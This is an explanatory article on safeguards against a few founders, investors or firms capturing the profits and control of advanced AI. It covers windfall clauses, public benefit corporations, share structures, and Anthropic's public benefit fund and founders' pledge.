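# Organisational safeguards against private capture of the gains from advanced AI

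## What private capture of AI gains would mean

Private capture of the gains from advanced AI would mean that a small group of founders, investors or staff keeps most of what the technology produces. The gains include money, in the form of profits and share value, and the power to decide what AI systems do and for whom. The concern is about developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. If their systems come to do much of the work that people now do for wages, income that reaches most households as pay could go to the owners of a few firms instead. Researchers, companies and public officials have proposed or built safeguards against this, including promises to give profits away, boards that answer to a nonprofit or a trust, legal protection for employees who speak out, and public ownership.

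### Keeping the money and controlling the use

A company can prevent private capture of the profits from AI without preventing private control over who uses it, or vice versa. Suppose a developer earns $100 billion in profit a year and its founder holds most of the votes. If the founder signs an enforceable contract to give 90% of the profit to charities around the world, most of the money leaves private hands. But the founder still decides who may use the strongest model, and can lend it to a favoured politician or refuse it to a competitor. If there is no such contract but an independent public body decides who gets access, the founder loses that control while the shareholders keep the whole $100 billion.

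*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction for capital in general. Capital can consolidate into larger pools, or the power to direct it can become more concentrated, and the paper argues that AI could increase both. It also suggests that the two could reinforce each other, because investors might find that they get the best returns by pooling as much capital as possible and delegating the decisions to a few people or AI agents. The two still need separate checks, partly because dividends and share sales appear in the accounts, while someone who privately uses an unreleased model for their own benefit may leave no trace outside the company.

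### Who could capture the gains

Founders are the obvious candidates to capture these gains because they tend to hold both large stakes and extra votes. Investors gain through dividends and a rising share price, and the largest can also negotiate rights to the technology, as Microsoft did with OpenAI. Staff receive shares as part of their pay and work with models before anyone outside the company can. A few also manage permissions and training, which gives them power that doesn't depend on their shares.

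A parent company that owns a developer, as SpaceX owns xAI, can take the developer's profits and direct its models without asking any outside shareholder in the developer. A government could also act through a developer, by contract, by order or by holding shares. This would be private capture if a small circle of officials used the systems for their own ends. For example, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) point out in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of wider elites or the public, and so take a larger share of national output.

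### Shares, votes and duties

Most of the safeguards are pieces of company law, so a few legal terms matter throughout.

A company's shareholders normally have a claim on money (any dividends the company pays and whatever their shares sell for) and a vote, chiefly on who sits on the board. The board appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Its directors owe a fiduciary duty, which means the law obliges them to act with care and loyalty in the interests of the company and its shareholders, not their own. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, discussed Elon Musk's offer for Twitter as an example in an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, rejecting the offer would have breached their duty, even if they had thought him the wrong man to police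 a public forum.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those the company affects, and a stated public purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs. Anthropic's purpose, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The form allows directors to refuse a lucrative deal for the public's sake but does much less to make them do so, because they have wide latitude in deciding what counts as a benefit, and members of the public who dislike the balance generally cannot sue. It also does not cap what shareholders may earn. The PBCs that were already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than the AI developers, so there is little experience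 to go on.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. It can earn and hold large sums, but it may not distribute profits to the people who run it, and it must use its charitable assets for its stated purpose. It can also own shares in a for-profit company or appoint that company's directors, and the OpenAI Foundation does both at OpenAI. In a purpose trust, trustees hold property for a purpose rather than for named beneficiaries. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust. It holds one share of Anthropic's Class T stock, which carries votes on directors but no economic rights.

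That single share shows that control of a company can be separate from ownership of it. Companies separate the two by issuing classes of shares with different votes and different claims on money. In a company with 100 shares, for example, the founder might hold 10 with ten votes each and the public 90 with one vote each. The founder would then get 10% of any dividend but cast 100 of the 190 votes, a majority. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap both hold shares with extra votes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10% of the company, by a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), yet they have a 50.1% majority among the shareholders who elect three of its seven directors. Selling shares widely to the public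 therefore spreads some of the money but may not spread control.

### How much innovators have kept in the past

Developers may well not keep most of the value they create, because innovators rarely have. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the American economy had captured about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations in the decades after the Second World War. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, explains how he reached this figure.

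Nordhaus started with how prices respond when technology improves. If a new process cuts the cost of a product from $10 to $8, the innovator keeps the gain if it can still charge $10, and buyers get it if competition pushes the price down to $8. Nordhaus counted only what he called Schumpeterian profits, which are profits above the normal return to investment and risk-taking. In his model, their size depends on how fast innovation raises productivity, what share of the benefit the innovator takes in the first year, and how quickly the extra profit shrinks as patents expire, rivals copy the idea and better products appear.

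He estimated that innovators in American business outside farming capture 7% of the benefit in the first year, and that this share erodes by 20% a year. At that rate, an innovator who begins with 7 cents of each dollar of yearly benefit would have about 2.3 cents after five years and less than one cent after ten. Buyers keep benefiting from the cheaper product, so the innovator's share over the innovation's whole life is far below 7%. From 1948 to 2001, the extra profits amounted to only 0.19% a year of the replacement cost of capital.

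Nordhaus then examined the dot-com boom, when shares in computing, software and telecommunications gained roughly $6 trillion in value between 1995 and 2000. With plausible values for the rest of the model, that rise made sense if entrepreneurs could keep 90% of the surplus they were creating. He estimated that they could keep about $400 billion. He speculated that investors had overestimated how much of an innovation's value its makers can keep. For the same reason, an AI company's share price may not be proof of capture.

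The 2.2% is an average, though, and the share varies widely. Weather forecasting relies on public knowledge, so nearly all the benefit goes to users, whereas drug makers with strong patents may keep a large fraction. The figure also excludes the ordinary return on capital, which shareholders receive on top. If AI produced benefits worth $100 trillion a year, even 2.2% would be $2.2 trillion a year, possibly for a handful of firms. The estimate measures only profit, not control over how the technology is used.

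### Why AI might be different

One reply to Nordhaus concerns labour. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers AI that lets machines perform every economically valuable task unaided and better than people. Several economic models predict that labour's share of income would then fall steeply. Labour is naturally spread evenly, because nobody can have more than one brain, while ownership of capital is concentrated and ownership of AI services even more so. The paper concludes that inequality would rise by default. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites earlier work by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), who found that automation can widen wealth inequality as capital owners take a larger share, and by Korinek and Stiglitz (2019), who showed that the outcome depends on policy and on how readily machines substitute for workers.

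This argument is strong on inequality but weaker on capture by developers, because the owners who gain might be landlords, chip makers, power companies or pension funds. It also shows why Nordhaus's figure is only partly reassuring. Falling prices help people in proportion to what they can spend, so someone who has lost their wage gains little from a cheaper product.

The other reply concerns the developers' market power. Nordhaus's extra profits fade because rivals catch up, but if only a few companies can train the best models, those profits might last. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country whose AI has a foreign owner. Its baseline holds the owner's income from the AI at about an eighth of national output, and foreign ownership of the country's capital levels off near 70%. If the owner can raise its markup as the model becomes more essential, foreign ownership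 reaches 82%. If firms built around AI also displace the firms that employed people, it reaches 95–99%. These figures come from assumptions rather than observation, but they show how sensitive the result is to competition. Even monopoly profits might take time to grow. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), they grow too slowly early in the transition to cover the losses of workers whom AI can replace.

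Bostrom and colleagues add the extreme case, in which the first developer of superintelligence (AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive abilities) gets so far ahead that nobody can catch up. They claim that extreme concentration is more likely during a transition to superintelligence than in ordinary times, but not that this extreme case is likely.

Evidence from the current market is mixed. The economist Gregory Daco argued in Fortune (2026) that large, integrated firms capture the gains at first in almost every technological revolution, and that labour's share could keep falling while gains stay concentrated in capital and in certain firms. But competition between developers looks fierce. OpenAI has cut prices aggressively, some business customers are looking for cheaper models, and Chinese developers give capable models away. Axios judged a winner-take-all market unlikely. For now, this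 resembles the pattern Nordhaus described, in which much of the benefit passes to users, but it is weak evidence about a world in which AI has replaced most labour or one developer has pulled far ahead.

### The money at present

The sums are already very large, and almost none of them are profit.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | about $17 billion |
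| Operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion | $567 million |
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion (funding round, November 2026) | about $1.63 trillion (stock market, 3 December 2026) |

The revenue figures and OpenAI's valuation come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which warns that the two companies have historically counted revenue differently. The losses are in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Growth is not guaranteed. OpenAI's annualised revenue, its current pace of sales projected over a year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus showed adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, according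 to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), but adjusted operating income is not the same as profit.

The private gains to date consist of share value. In its initial public offering, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. The founders' combined stake was worth nearly $150 billion at that price, and they sold more than 23 million shares for roughly $1.9 billion. Thousands of employees stood to become millionaires on paper.

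Paper wealth of this kind can change quickly. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reported that the shares fell to $73.85 within a week of the listing and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December. Khaleej Times valued the company at $2 trillion when the share price was $111.50, while CNA valued it at $1.63 trillion when the price was higher, which implies that they used different share counts. Despite this uncertainty, founders and early investors can turn expected profits into cash years before the profits arrive, if they ever do. Control doesn't depend on profit either, since a company losing $10.9 billion a quarter still decides who may use its best model.

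### The common good principle

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a common good principle that can be used to judge private capture. It holds that anyone who builds superintelligence should do so for everyone's benefit and in line with moral ideals that many people hold in common, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28*, which reproduces it. A later version is the last of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which are guidelines for AI research and policy. It states that the benefit should go to all humanity "rather than one state or organization", as quoted in a legislative resolution on LegiScan, a database of bills. That wording covers capture by a government as well as by a company.

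Bostrom and colleagues later argued from fairness for sharing the gains. If building superintelligence risks catastrophe, everyone bears that risk, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI, so she should get a commensurate part of the benefit if things go well. They also appeal to self-interest. An extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are, and something similar holds for power. Most people would rather be sure of running their own life than take a 10% chance of running ten people's lives and a 90% chance of running none. While nobody knows who will win, nearly everyone has reason to want a scheme that shares the winnings, because it works like insurance.

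The same reasoning explains why Bostrom wanted people to adopt the principle early, before anyone knew who stood to gain from ignoring it. A commenter in the reading group objected that everyone would favour the principle beforehand, but a party that had gained an advantage would be unlikely to share it, least of all with competitors. A statement of principle does little to meet this objection because it binds nobody. A contract might meet it, provided that the developers sign while they are still unsure which of them will have to pay.

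## The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a contract in which a developer promises, while it is still far from earning enormous profits, to give away part of them if they ever arrive. Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in *Superintelligence*, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference page *Windfall Clause*. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues then worked it out in detail in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), written at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, with OpenAI among their funders. They were not very confident that companies should adopt it, all things considered, but thought it deserved serious study.

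### How the promise works

The signatory is a company that builds or uses AI capable of earning extreme profits, or is trying to. It signs voluntarily, but the promise then binds it. The other party to the contract is a distributor, a separate body that would receive the money and spend it for the public's benefit. As a party to the contract, the distributor has a legal right to demand payment.

The amount the company owes depends on its yearly profit before income tax, as a share of gross world product, the total output of all the world's economies. O'Keefe and colleagues treat a profit of 1% or more of world product as a windfall. They preferred a share to a fixed sum because AI might enlarge the whole economy. If world output grew tenfold, a profit of a trillion dollars would be much less remarkable than it is now. A shorter conference version, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), defined a windfall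 qualitatively, as profits that a firm could not earn without fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI.

The payments work like income tax brackets, in which each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. Crossing a threshold therefore never leaves a company with less money, and gives it no sudden reason to hide profit. The table applies the report's illustrative rates to two imaginary companies in a world economy of $120 trillion, roughly its present size. One earns $200 billion a year, as a very profitable company might today, and the other earns $6 trillion, or 5% of world product.

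| Slice of profit | Rate | Owed on $200 billion | Owed on $6 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.1% of world product (up to $120 billion) | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% ($120 billion to $1.2 trillion) | 1% | $0.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% ($1.2 trillion to $12 trillion) | 20% | none | $960 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | none | none |
| Total | | $0.8 billion (0.4% of profit) | $970.8 billion (16.2% of profit) |

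The 1% rate is about what a typical large American company already gives to charity. O'Keefe and colleagues included it so that companies and distributors could practise while the sums were small, and so that a company that had paid for years would find it harder to argue in court that the contract didn't bind it. Few companies would owe even the 1%. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world product, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco reached the second bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the third.

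These rates are a weak safeguard against private capture. The $970.8 billion would come to roughly $120 a year for each person on Earth, while more than $5 trillion would stay with the company. The rates also apply to each company separately, so they would collect little from an oligopoly. Five companies that each earned 0.9% of world product would make $5.4 trillion in total and owe $48 billion, while a single company with the same profit would owe about $851 billion. But O'Keefe and colleagues offered the brackets as a proof of concept, and a real contract could set higher rates or lower thresholds.

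They also left the choice of recipient open and sketched three possibilities. The first is a fund with managers from several countries, who would make grants wherever the evidence suggested the money would do most good. Usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity for misusing its money, so the fund's charter could give an outside party the right to monitor and sue the managers. The second is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third is a fund that would pay teams to apply AI to goals governments already share, such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

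### Why a company might sign

A signatory gets the benefits immediately and pays much later, if ever. According to the report, signing should bring goodwill from customers and an advantage in hiring, since many AI researchers prefer socially responsible employers. The report cites a study in which firms with a strong reputation for responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. A government might also hesitate to seize a company that had already promised its citizens a share.

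The report gives a precedent for that last motive. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made so much from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that its profits became a political liability. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

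The expected cost in 2020 looked small. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when forecasts put world product at $268 trillion, and so owes $488 billion a year. They gave it a 1% chance of getting there, assumed that it would then pay the same amount for ever, and reduced the value of each payment by 10% for every year of waiting. The promise then cost $649 million in 2010 dollars, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave that year. (Dividing by 1.1 for each year, the usual way to apply a 10% rate, gives about $1.1 billion.)

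This estimate depends heavily on the odds and timing of a windfall. With a 10% chance and a wait of ten years, the same payments would cost about $207 billion. Neither set of odds is a forecast, but a developer that investors value at more than $1 trillion can hardly treat extreme profits as a remote possibility. O'Keefe and colleagues expected this problem and called the project time-sensitive, because a company with a clear prospect of a windfall has more to lose by signing.

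### Whether directors may promise the money

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars would not breach directors' fiduciary duty in Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated. Delaware courts rarely second-guess business decisions, and they accept that gifts can benefit a company through goodwill. They require gifts to be reasonable, and they use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide.

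The company earning 5% of world product would exceed that guide, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to stock options. In 2005, when investors valued Facebook at $100 million, the company granted Mark Zuckerberg options that brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax when he exercised them in 2012 and 2013. That sum would have been absurd pay at Facebook in 2005, yet the grant was probably reasonable given what anyone knew then.

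A shareholder who objected would generally have three years from the signing to sue. After that, Delaware courts would be reluctant to cancel the contractual rights of a distributor that had done nothing wrong. No American court has struck down a corporate gift in a modern case, but none has ruled on a promise this large. The legal argument for the clause weakens as its expected cost rises, so directors signing now would have more to justify than directors signing in 2020. OpenAI and Anthropic may have more room than the ordinary corporations in the report's analysis, because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose.

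### Whether a clause would make a race safer

A company might also sign because it fears what its rivals will do otherwise. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explored this by adding a windfall clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model of an AI race.

In the model, firms compete to be first to build transformative AI. Each firm is randomly assigned a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety is also the probability that the world avoids disaster. Everybody gets 0 in a disaster. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a firm minds losing. If e is 0.5, a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster.

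When the firms know one another's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. If the leader has safety s and a capability lead of d, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − d. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it expects (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the firms. These payoffs are equal when s = d/e, so d/e is the highest level of safety the leader can choose without tempting the runner-up to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

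Now suppose both firms have promised half the prize to good causes, and each regards those donations as only 20% as bad as a disaster. Half the prize will go to the same causes whoever wins, so the gap between winning and losing shrinks and the runner-up has less reason to cut corners. The leader can then raise its safety to 0.72. Although it gives away half the prize, its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to about 0.65 because the prize is much more likely to survive. The runner-up's rises from 0.20 to about 0.47.

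Bova and colleagues found that firms gain from joining under a wide range of conditions. In their main example, two firms that do not yet know who is ahead would both gain from pledging the entire prize, provided they consider the donations at most about 40% as bad as a disaster. When the race is more dangerous, for example because it has more competitors, firms would gain from joining even if they disliked the donations more. A leader that learns it is ahead usually still wants to keep the clause, although it would prefer a weaker one. The exception is a leader so far in front that it can already take full safety precautions. It gains nothing from the clause and loses whatever it gives away. This is a problem because the rest of the world would most want to bind a developer that nobody can catch.

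In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single holdout can block it. The model also assumes that there is one winner, that a disaster hurts all firms equally, and that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues left several cases to later work: those in which several firms win, firms renegotiate, some competitors are not companies, or firms know their own strength but not their rivals'. The last case is probably closest to reality.

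The size of the pledge also matters a lot. Under the report's brackets, a company earning 5% of world product gives up about 16% of its profit. If the two firms in the example above pledged 16% of the prize instead of half, the leader's safety would rise only from 0.40 to 0.46. The model therefore supports a much larger pledge than the brackets specify.

### Getting out of the contract

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike doubted that any contract could withstand the incentive to escape it. O'Keefe published Leike's 2020 critique as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* (2022). Leike imagined a company with $11 trillion in yearly profit that would rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to avoid paying under a clause that had cost perhaps $10 million to draft, a ratio of a million to one. In the most lopsided case he examined, McDonald's spent several million dollars suing two activists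 for libel, while the activists spent about £30,000 over ten years, a ratio of less than a thousand to one.

Leike admitted that his numbers were invented, and under the report's brackets they are too high. In a $120 trillion economy, a developer with a profit of $11 trillion would owe just under $2 trillion, and it would have no reason to spend more than that to escape the debt. The recipients would also have reason to spend heavily, if they could raise the money. A commenter, Brad West, added that extra spending on lawyers eventually buys very little. O'Keefe was "not very sold" on the critique. In his reply he suggested naming one or a few recipients, so that somebody had a strong motive to sue, and making the developer pay their legal costs. He also wanted to turn the promise into a financial security, which he thought would be easier to enforce. These measures help against a company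 with many lawyers, but less against one that can bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers, a danger that the original report acknowledged and could only partly address.

John Bridge, then a law student, argued in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* that the contract could fail even in an honest court. He was writing about English law but suspected that other common-law countries have the same difficulty. If a developer broke the contract before the windfall arrived, perhaps by selling its most promising technology, the distributor could claim damages for the payments it expected. But English courts ignore losses that amount to "remote speculation", so the distributor would have to use evidence that the company controls to persuade a sceptical judge that the company had been about to earn 1% of world product.

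The distributor could instead ask the court to order the developer to keep its promise. English courts refuse such an order if the promise was a pure gift, if they think money is an adequate remedy, or if the order would force the developer to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. A developer on the verge of a windfall can therefore either pay or take a chance on not having to, and Bridge expected it to take the chance.

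Courts would cope better with a company that had already reported windfall profits and refused to pay. Will Greenman, discussing the post with Bridge, agreed that the distributor could easily prove its loss in that case, but thought subtler, earlier breaches would be the problem. Bridge suggested letting a panel of experts value the loss. He also suggested promising a unique class of shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order a party to hand over something the recipient cannot buy elsewhere. He did not think any of his remedies was foolproof. The parties could also choose the law of another jurisdiction. In a companion post, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, he found English and Delaware law similar but listed several differences that might make enforcement harder in Britain.

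### Profits that move or never appear

A company could also keep the contract but arrange to owe nothing under it. O'Keefe and colleagues have good answers to the simpler ways of doing this. If the company moves profits to a subsidiary, the contract can count the profits of the whole group. If it tries to empty its accounts by paying dividends first, the law requires it to set aside what it owes before paying shareholders.

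Selling the technology to a company outside the clause is harder to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price counts as profit, so shareholders would lose by selling for less than the technology was worth to the company. As a counterexample, Bridge describes a large shareholder who privately believes that one business unit has an 80% chance of triggering the clause, while the market does not expect it to. The shareholder pushes the company to exchange the unit for shares in a firm not bound by the clause, and the company gives those shares to its own shareholders. The recorded price is low, and the same people still own a claim on the windfall.

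A developer might also report no profit for years because it spends everything on growth. O'Keefe and colleagues worried about needless capital spending but left the treatment of reinvested money to later work. A clause based on profit would collect nothing from a loss-making company such as OpenAI, even if its early investors sold their shares at a valuation above $1 trillion. Basing payments on market value would avoid this problem, and the report considers that option promising, but the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

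### Who would direct the money

Larks, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted that a company might pay but objected to who would control the payments. In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023), Larks argued that nobody could define "the benefit of humanity" tightly enough to restrain a chief executive who had influence over the fund. A commenter's summary, which Larks endorsed, gives the example of a chief executive who owns 10% of a company and so gets 10% of the profit without a clause. If a clause commits half the profit to charity, the same person keeps 5% and directs the donated 50%. Someone with strong political interests may prefer that. Rivals would then fear losing even more, and the race would become more dangerous.

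Another commenter pointed out that the developer does not control the recipients proposed in the report. Larks replied that the criticism concerned how companies would probably carry out the idea. The report gives some basis for this worry, because it suggests winning companies' support by giving them some influence over the spending. The model by Bova and colleagues leaves the worry out by assuming that the winner and the losers value the donations equally, which is why a pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing. If the winner valued the donations as much as its own profits, and the losers disliked them as much as they disliked the winner's profits, the gap would stay the same and the race would be no safer.

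Larks's own solution was to fix the recipients in advance and have all developers choose the same ones. One option was equal cash payments to everyone in the world. This seems to answer most of the objection, though it makes the contract less attractive to any chief executive who hoped to decide where the money went.

### Sharing ownership early instead

Many of these difficulties arise because the company owes almost nothing until its profits are enormous. A public fund that already owned shares would receive dividends alongside every other shareholder, so nobody would have to extract a special payment from a company at the height of its power. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss one version, the Sovereign Automation Fund, in which a government or nonprofit would buy shares in AI companies and give people dividends and votes that they could not sell. They concede that the windfall clause spreads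 only money, whereas this fund would also spread control.

The disadvantage is the immediate cost, which for a tenth of Anthropic would be about $163 billion at its valuation in early December 2026. A board that wanted to keep the fund out could also adopt a "poison pill", a defence that dilutes any buyer whose stake passes a limit, which can be as low as 10%. Some companies have share structures that make it impossible to buy meaningful control.

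As a compromise between the two ideas, a developer could promise the distributor non-voting shares, or bonds that convert into shares only after a windfall. The company could also sell new investors shares with a prior claim on profits, which might reassure those who would otherwise prefer a competitor that had promised nothing. Giving the distributor shares at the start would avoid more of the enforcement problems, but this is cheap only while a company is young, which today's largest developers no longer are.

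### Whether any developer has signed

No developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. Larks, writing in 2023, knew of no firm that had signed one or something similar and backed it with a legally binding trust. A firm could have signed later or in secret, but a secret agreement is unlikely because the firm would forgo most of the goodwill that was supposed to make signing worthwhile. OpenAI's capped return, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite as related to their idea, limited what each investor could receive and did not depend on the company's share of gross world product.

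## Company-run funds and founders' pledges

AI developers have been more willing to promise shares than to commit future profits. On 18 October 2026, a month before its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Its seven founders had already pledged to give away 80% of their own stakes. A year before Anthropic's announcement, the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to health and to helping society withstand the risks of AI. Companies and founders can give shares before enormous profits arrive. Unlike a windfall clause, however, the Anthropic pledges as announced give no outside body the right to demand payment.

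### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

The fund would be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. In *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, Sultan and Shah reported for Reuters that shareholders had to approve it first. The board could then add another 2% of Anthropic's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, which Anthropic had not disclosed. The fund might support nonprofits, pay money directly to "specific populations" or help workers whom AI affects. Anthropic ruled out using the equity for lobbying or political contributions in any country, although a company can also gain influence through ordinary grants.

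Coverage of the listing does not make clear whether shareholders have approved the fund or what baseline the board has chosen. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) mentions the 5% in summarising the registration statement of 26 October. In November, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, still described the commitment as a pledge of "at least 5%". Anthropic had said in October that it would publish the valuation thresholds and the fund's governance in the coming months. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote through their own LLC. If the vote on the fund comes after the listing and needs only an ordinary majority, they can pass or defeat the plan alone.

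How large the fund could become depends on what "every 50%" means. Suppose Anthropic's value rises to ten times the baseline. If each threshold is 50% above the one before, the company passes five, at about 1.5, 2.25, 3.4, 5.1 and 7.6 times the baseline. These add 10% to the original 5%, for a total of 15%. If the thresholds are instead spaced at half the baseline, the increase of nine times the baseline covers 18 of them. These add 36%, for a total of 41%.

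| Value relative to the baseline | Largest allocation if each step is 50% above the last | Largest allocation if each step is half the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7% | 9% |
| 5 times | 11% | 21% |
| 10 times | 15% | 41% |
| 25 times | 19% | 101% |

The wording that Reuters reported, "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline", fits either reading. The compounding reading is more likely, because the other would eventually allot more shares than exist, but it would take the published thresholds to be sure. Whether the board could already add 2% depends on the baseline. It could if the baseline is the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May 2026, because the valuation of $1.63 trillion in early December was 69% higher. If the baseline is instead the offering price of $83 a share, the shares have not yet risen enough, because the record price of $122.18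 was only 47% higher.

In either case the board may decline to add anything. Anthropic defended the formula by contrasting it with awards that give executives more shares as a company grows. "We are instead directing that equity to the public benefit," it said, as quoted in Qazinform's *Anthropic pledges shares for public good*. Shares that the fund gives away dilute the other shareholders just as an executive's would, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But nobody has a legal claim to the fund's extra 2%, whereas an executive usually has a contract and can sue if the company reaches the milestone and withholds the shares.

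### When the money leaves the company

A company that puts its own shares into a fund it owns gives nothing away until the fund donates them. If outside shareholders hold 95 shares and the company issues another five to an LLC it owns, the outside shareholders still have a claim on the entire business, because the other five shares belong to the company. If the LLC then gives its five shares to a charity, the charity owns 5% of the business and the outside shareholders' claim falls to 95%.

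If the LLC instead sells the shares to an investor, outside shareholders are diluted at once, but the cash stays in the group until someone donates it. Dividends would be even less useful to the public at first, since any that Anthropic paid to its own fund would also stay in the group. Anthropic does not expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future, according to Kahawatungu. Similarly, Anthropic gets no tax deduction until shares reach a public charity, two philanthropy specialists told the Associated Press in a report on Boston 25 News.

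As the owner, Anthropic decides how much the fund pays out and to whom. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. So the people ultimately responsible for the fund are not all founders or investors, but none of them is accountable to the people it is meant to help. An LLC's owner can also generally rewrite its rules or close it down, unless the owner has limited its own power to do so in a contract or in its charter. When Anthropic publishes the fund's governance, the most important thing to look for is whether it will limit its power in this way.

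Anthropic might have good reasons to delay. Zinner puts its contractual payments due in the year after September 2026 at $70.7 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. The fund's 5% was worth about $82 billion at the early-December valuation. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its listing and the private share sale alongside it, so it is not short of cash now. In a worse year, a board responsible for both the bills and the fund would have to choose between them. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the "real test" of Anthropic's mission would come when public benefit became costly.

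A conventional private foundation would have given Anthropic less freedom. Such a foundation must normally pay out about 5% of its assets each year, or roughly $4 billion on a fund of $82 billion. An LLC has no such minimum and discloses less. It can also do things that a charity can't, including making some kinds of payments to individuals. Anthropic said it chose this structure for its flexibility. According to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), the company argued that "bolder approaches may be needed" than the $200 million it had already committed to studying AI's economic effects. If AI did put millions of people out of work within a few years, a fund that could send them cash would be more useful than one restricted to grants. The lack of a minimum payout also lets the company hold the shares for decades.

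The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, accused Anthropic of "playing games" and of seeking public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but would not get too excited until he saw evidence of what the fund was doing. He advised Anthropic to support effective existing nonprofits and to avoid the "arrogance" of earlier technology barons who mistook their business expertise for philanthropic wisdom. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University, saw the announcement more as an intention to act later than as action now.

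Marcus is right about control. His charge of resisting disclosure is harder to judge, because Anthropic could still answer it by publishing the fund's rules and a public-benefit report, as it has promised. Mittendorf's description seems the most accurate for the fund as it stood in October.

### The founders' pledge

The founders' pledge is larger than the fund. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and argued that people made rich by AI have a responsibility to address its economic consequences. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, used the share price from the last private funding round to value the seven founders' combined stakes at $99.3 billion and the pledged 80% at $79.4 billion. At the offering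 price of $83 a share, the pledge was worth more than $110 billion. Each founder would still have several billion dollars after honouring it.

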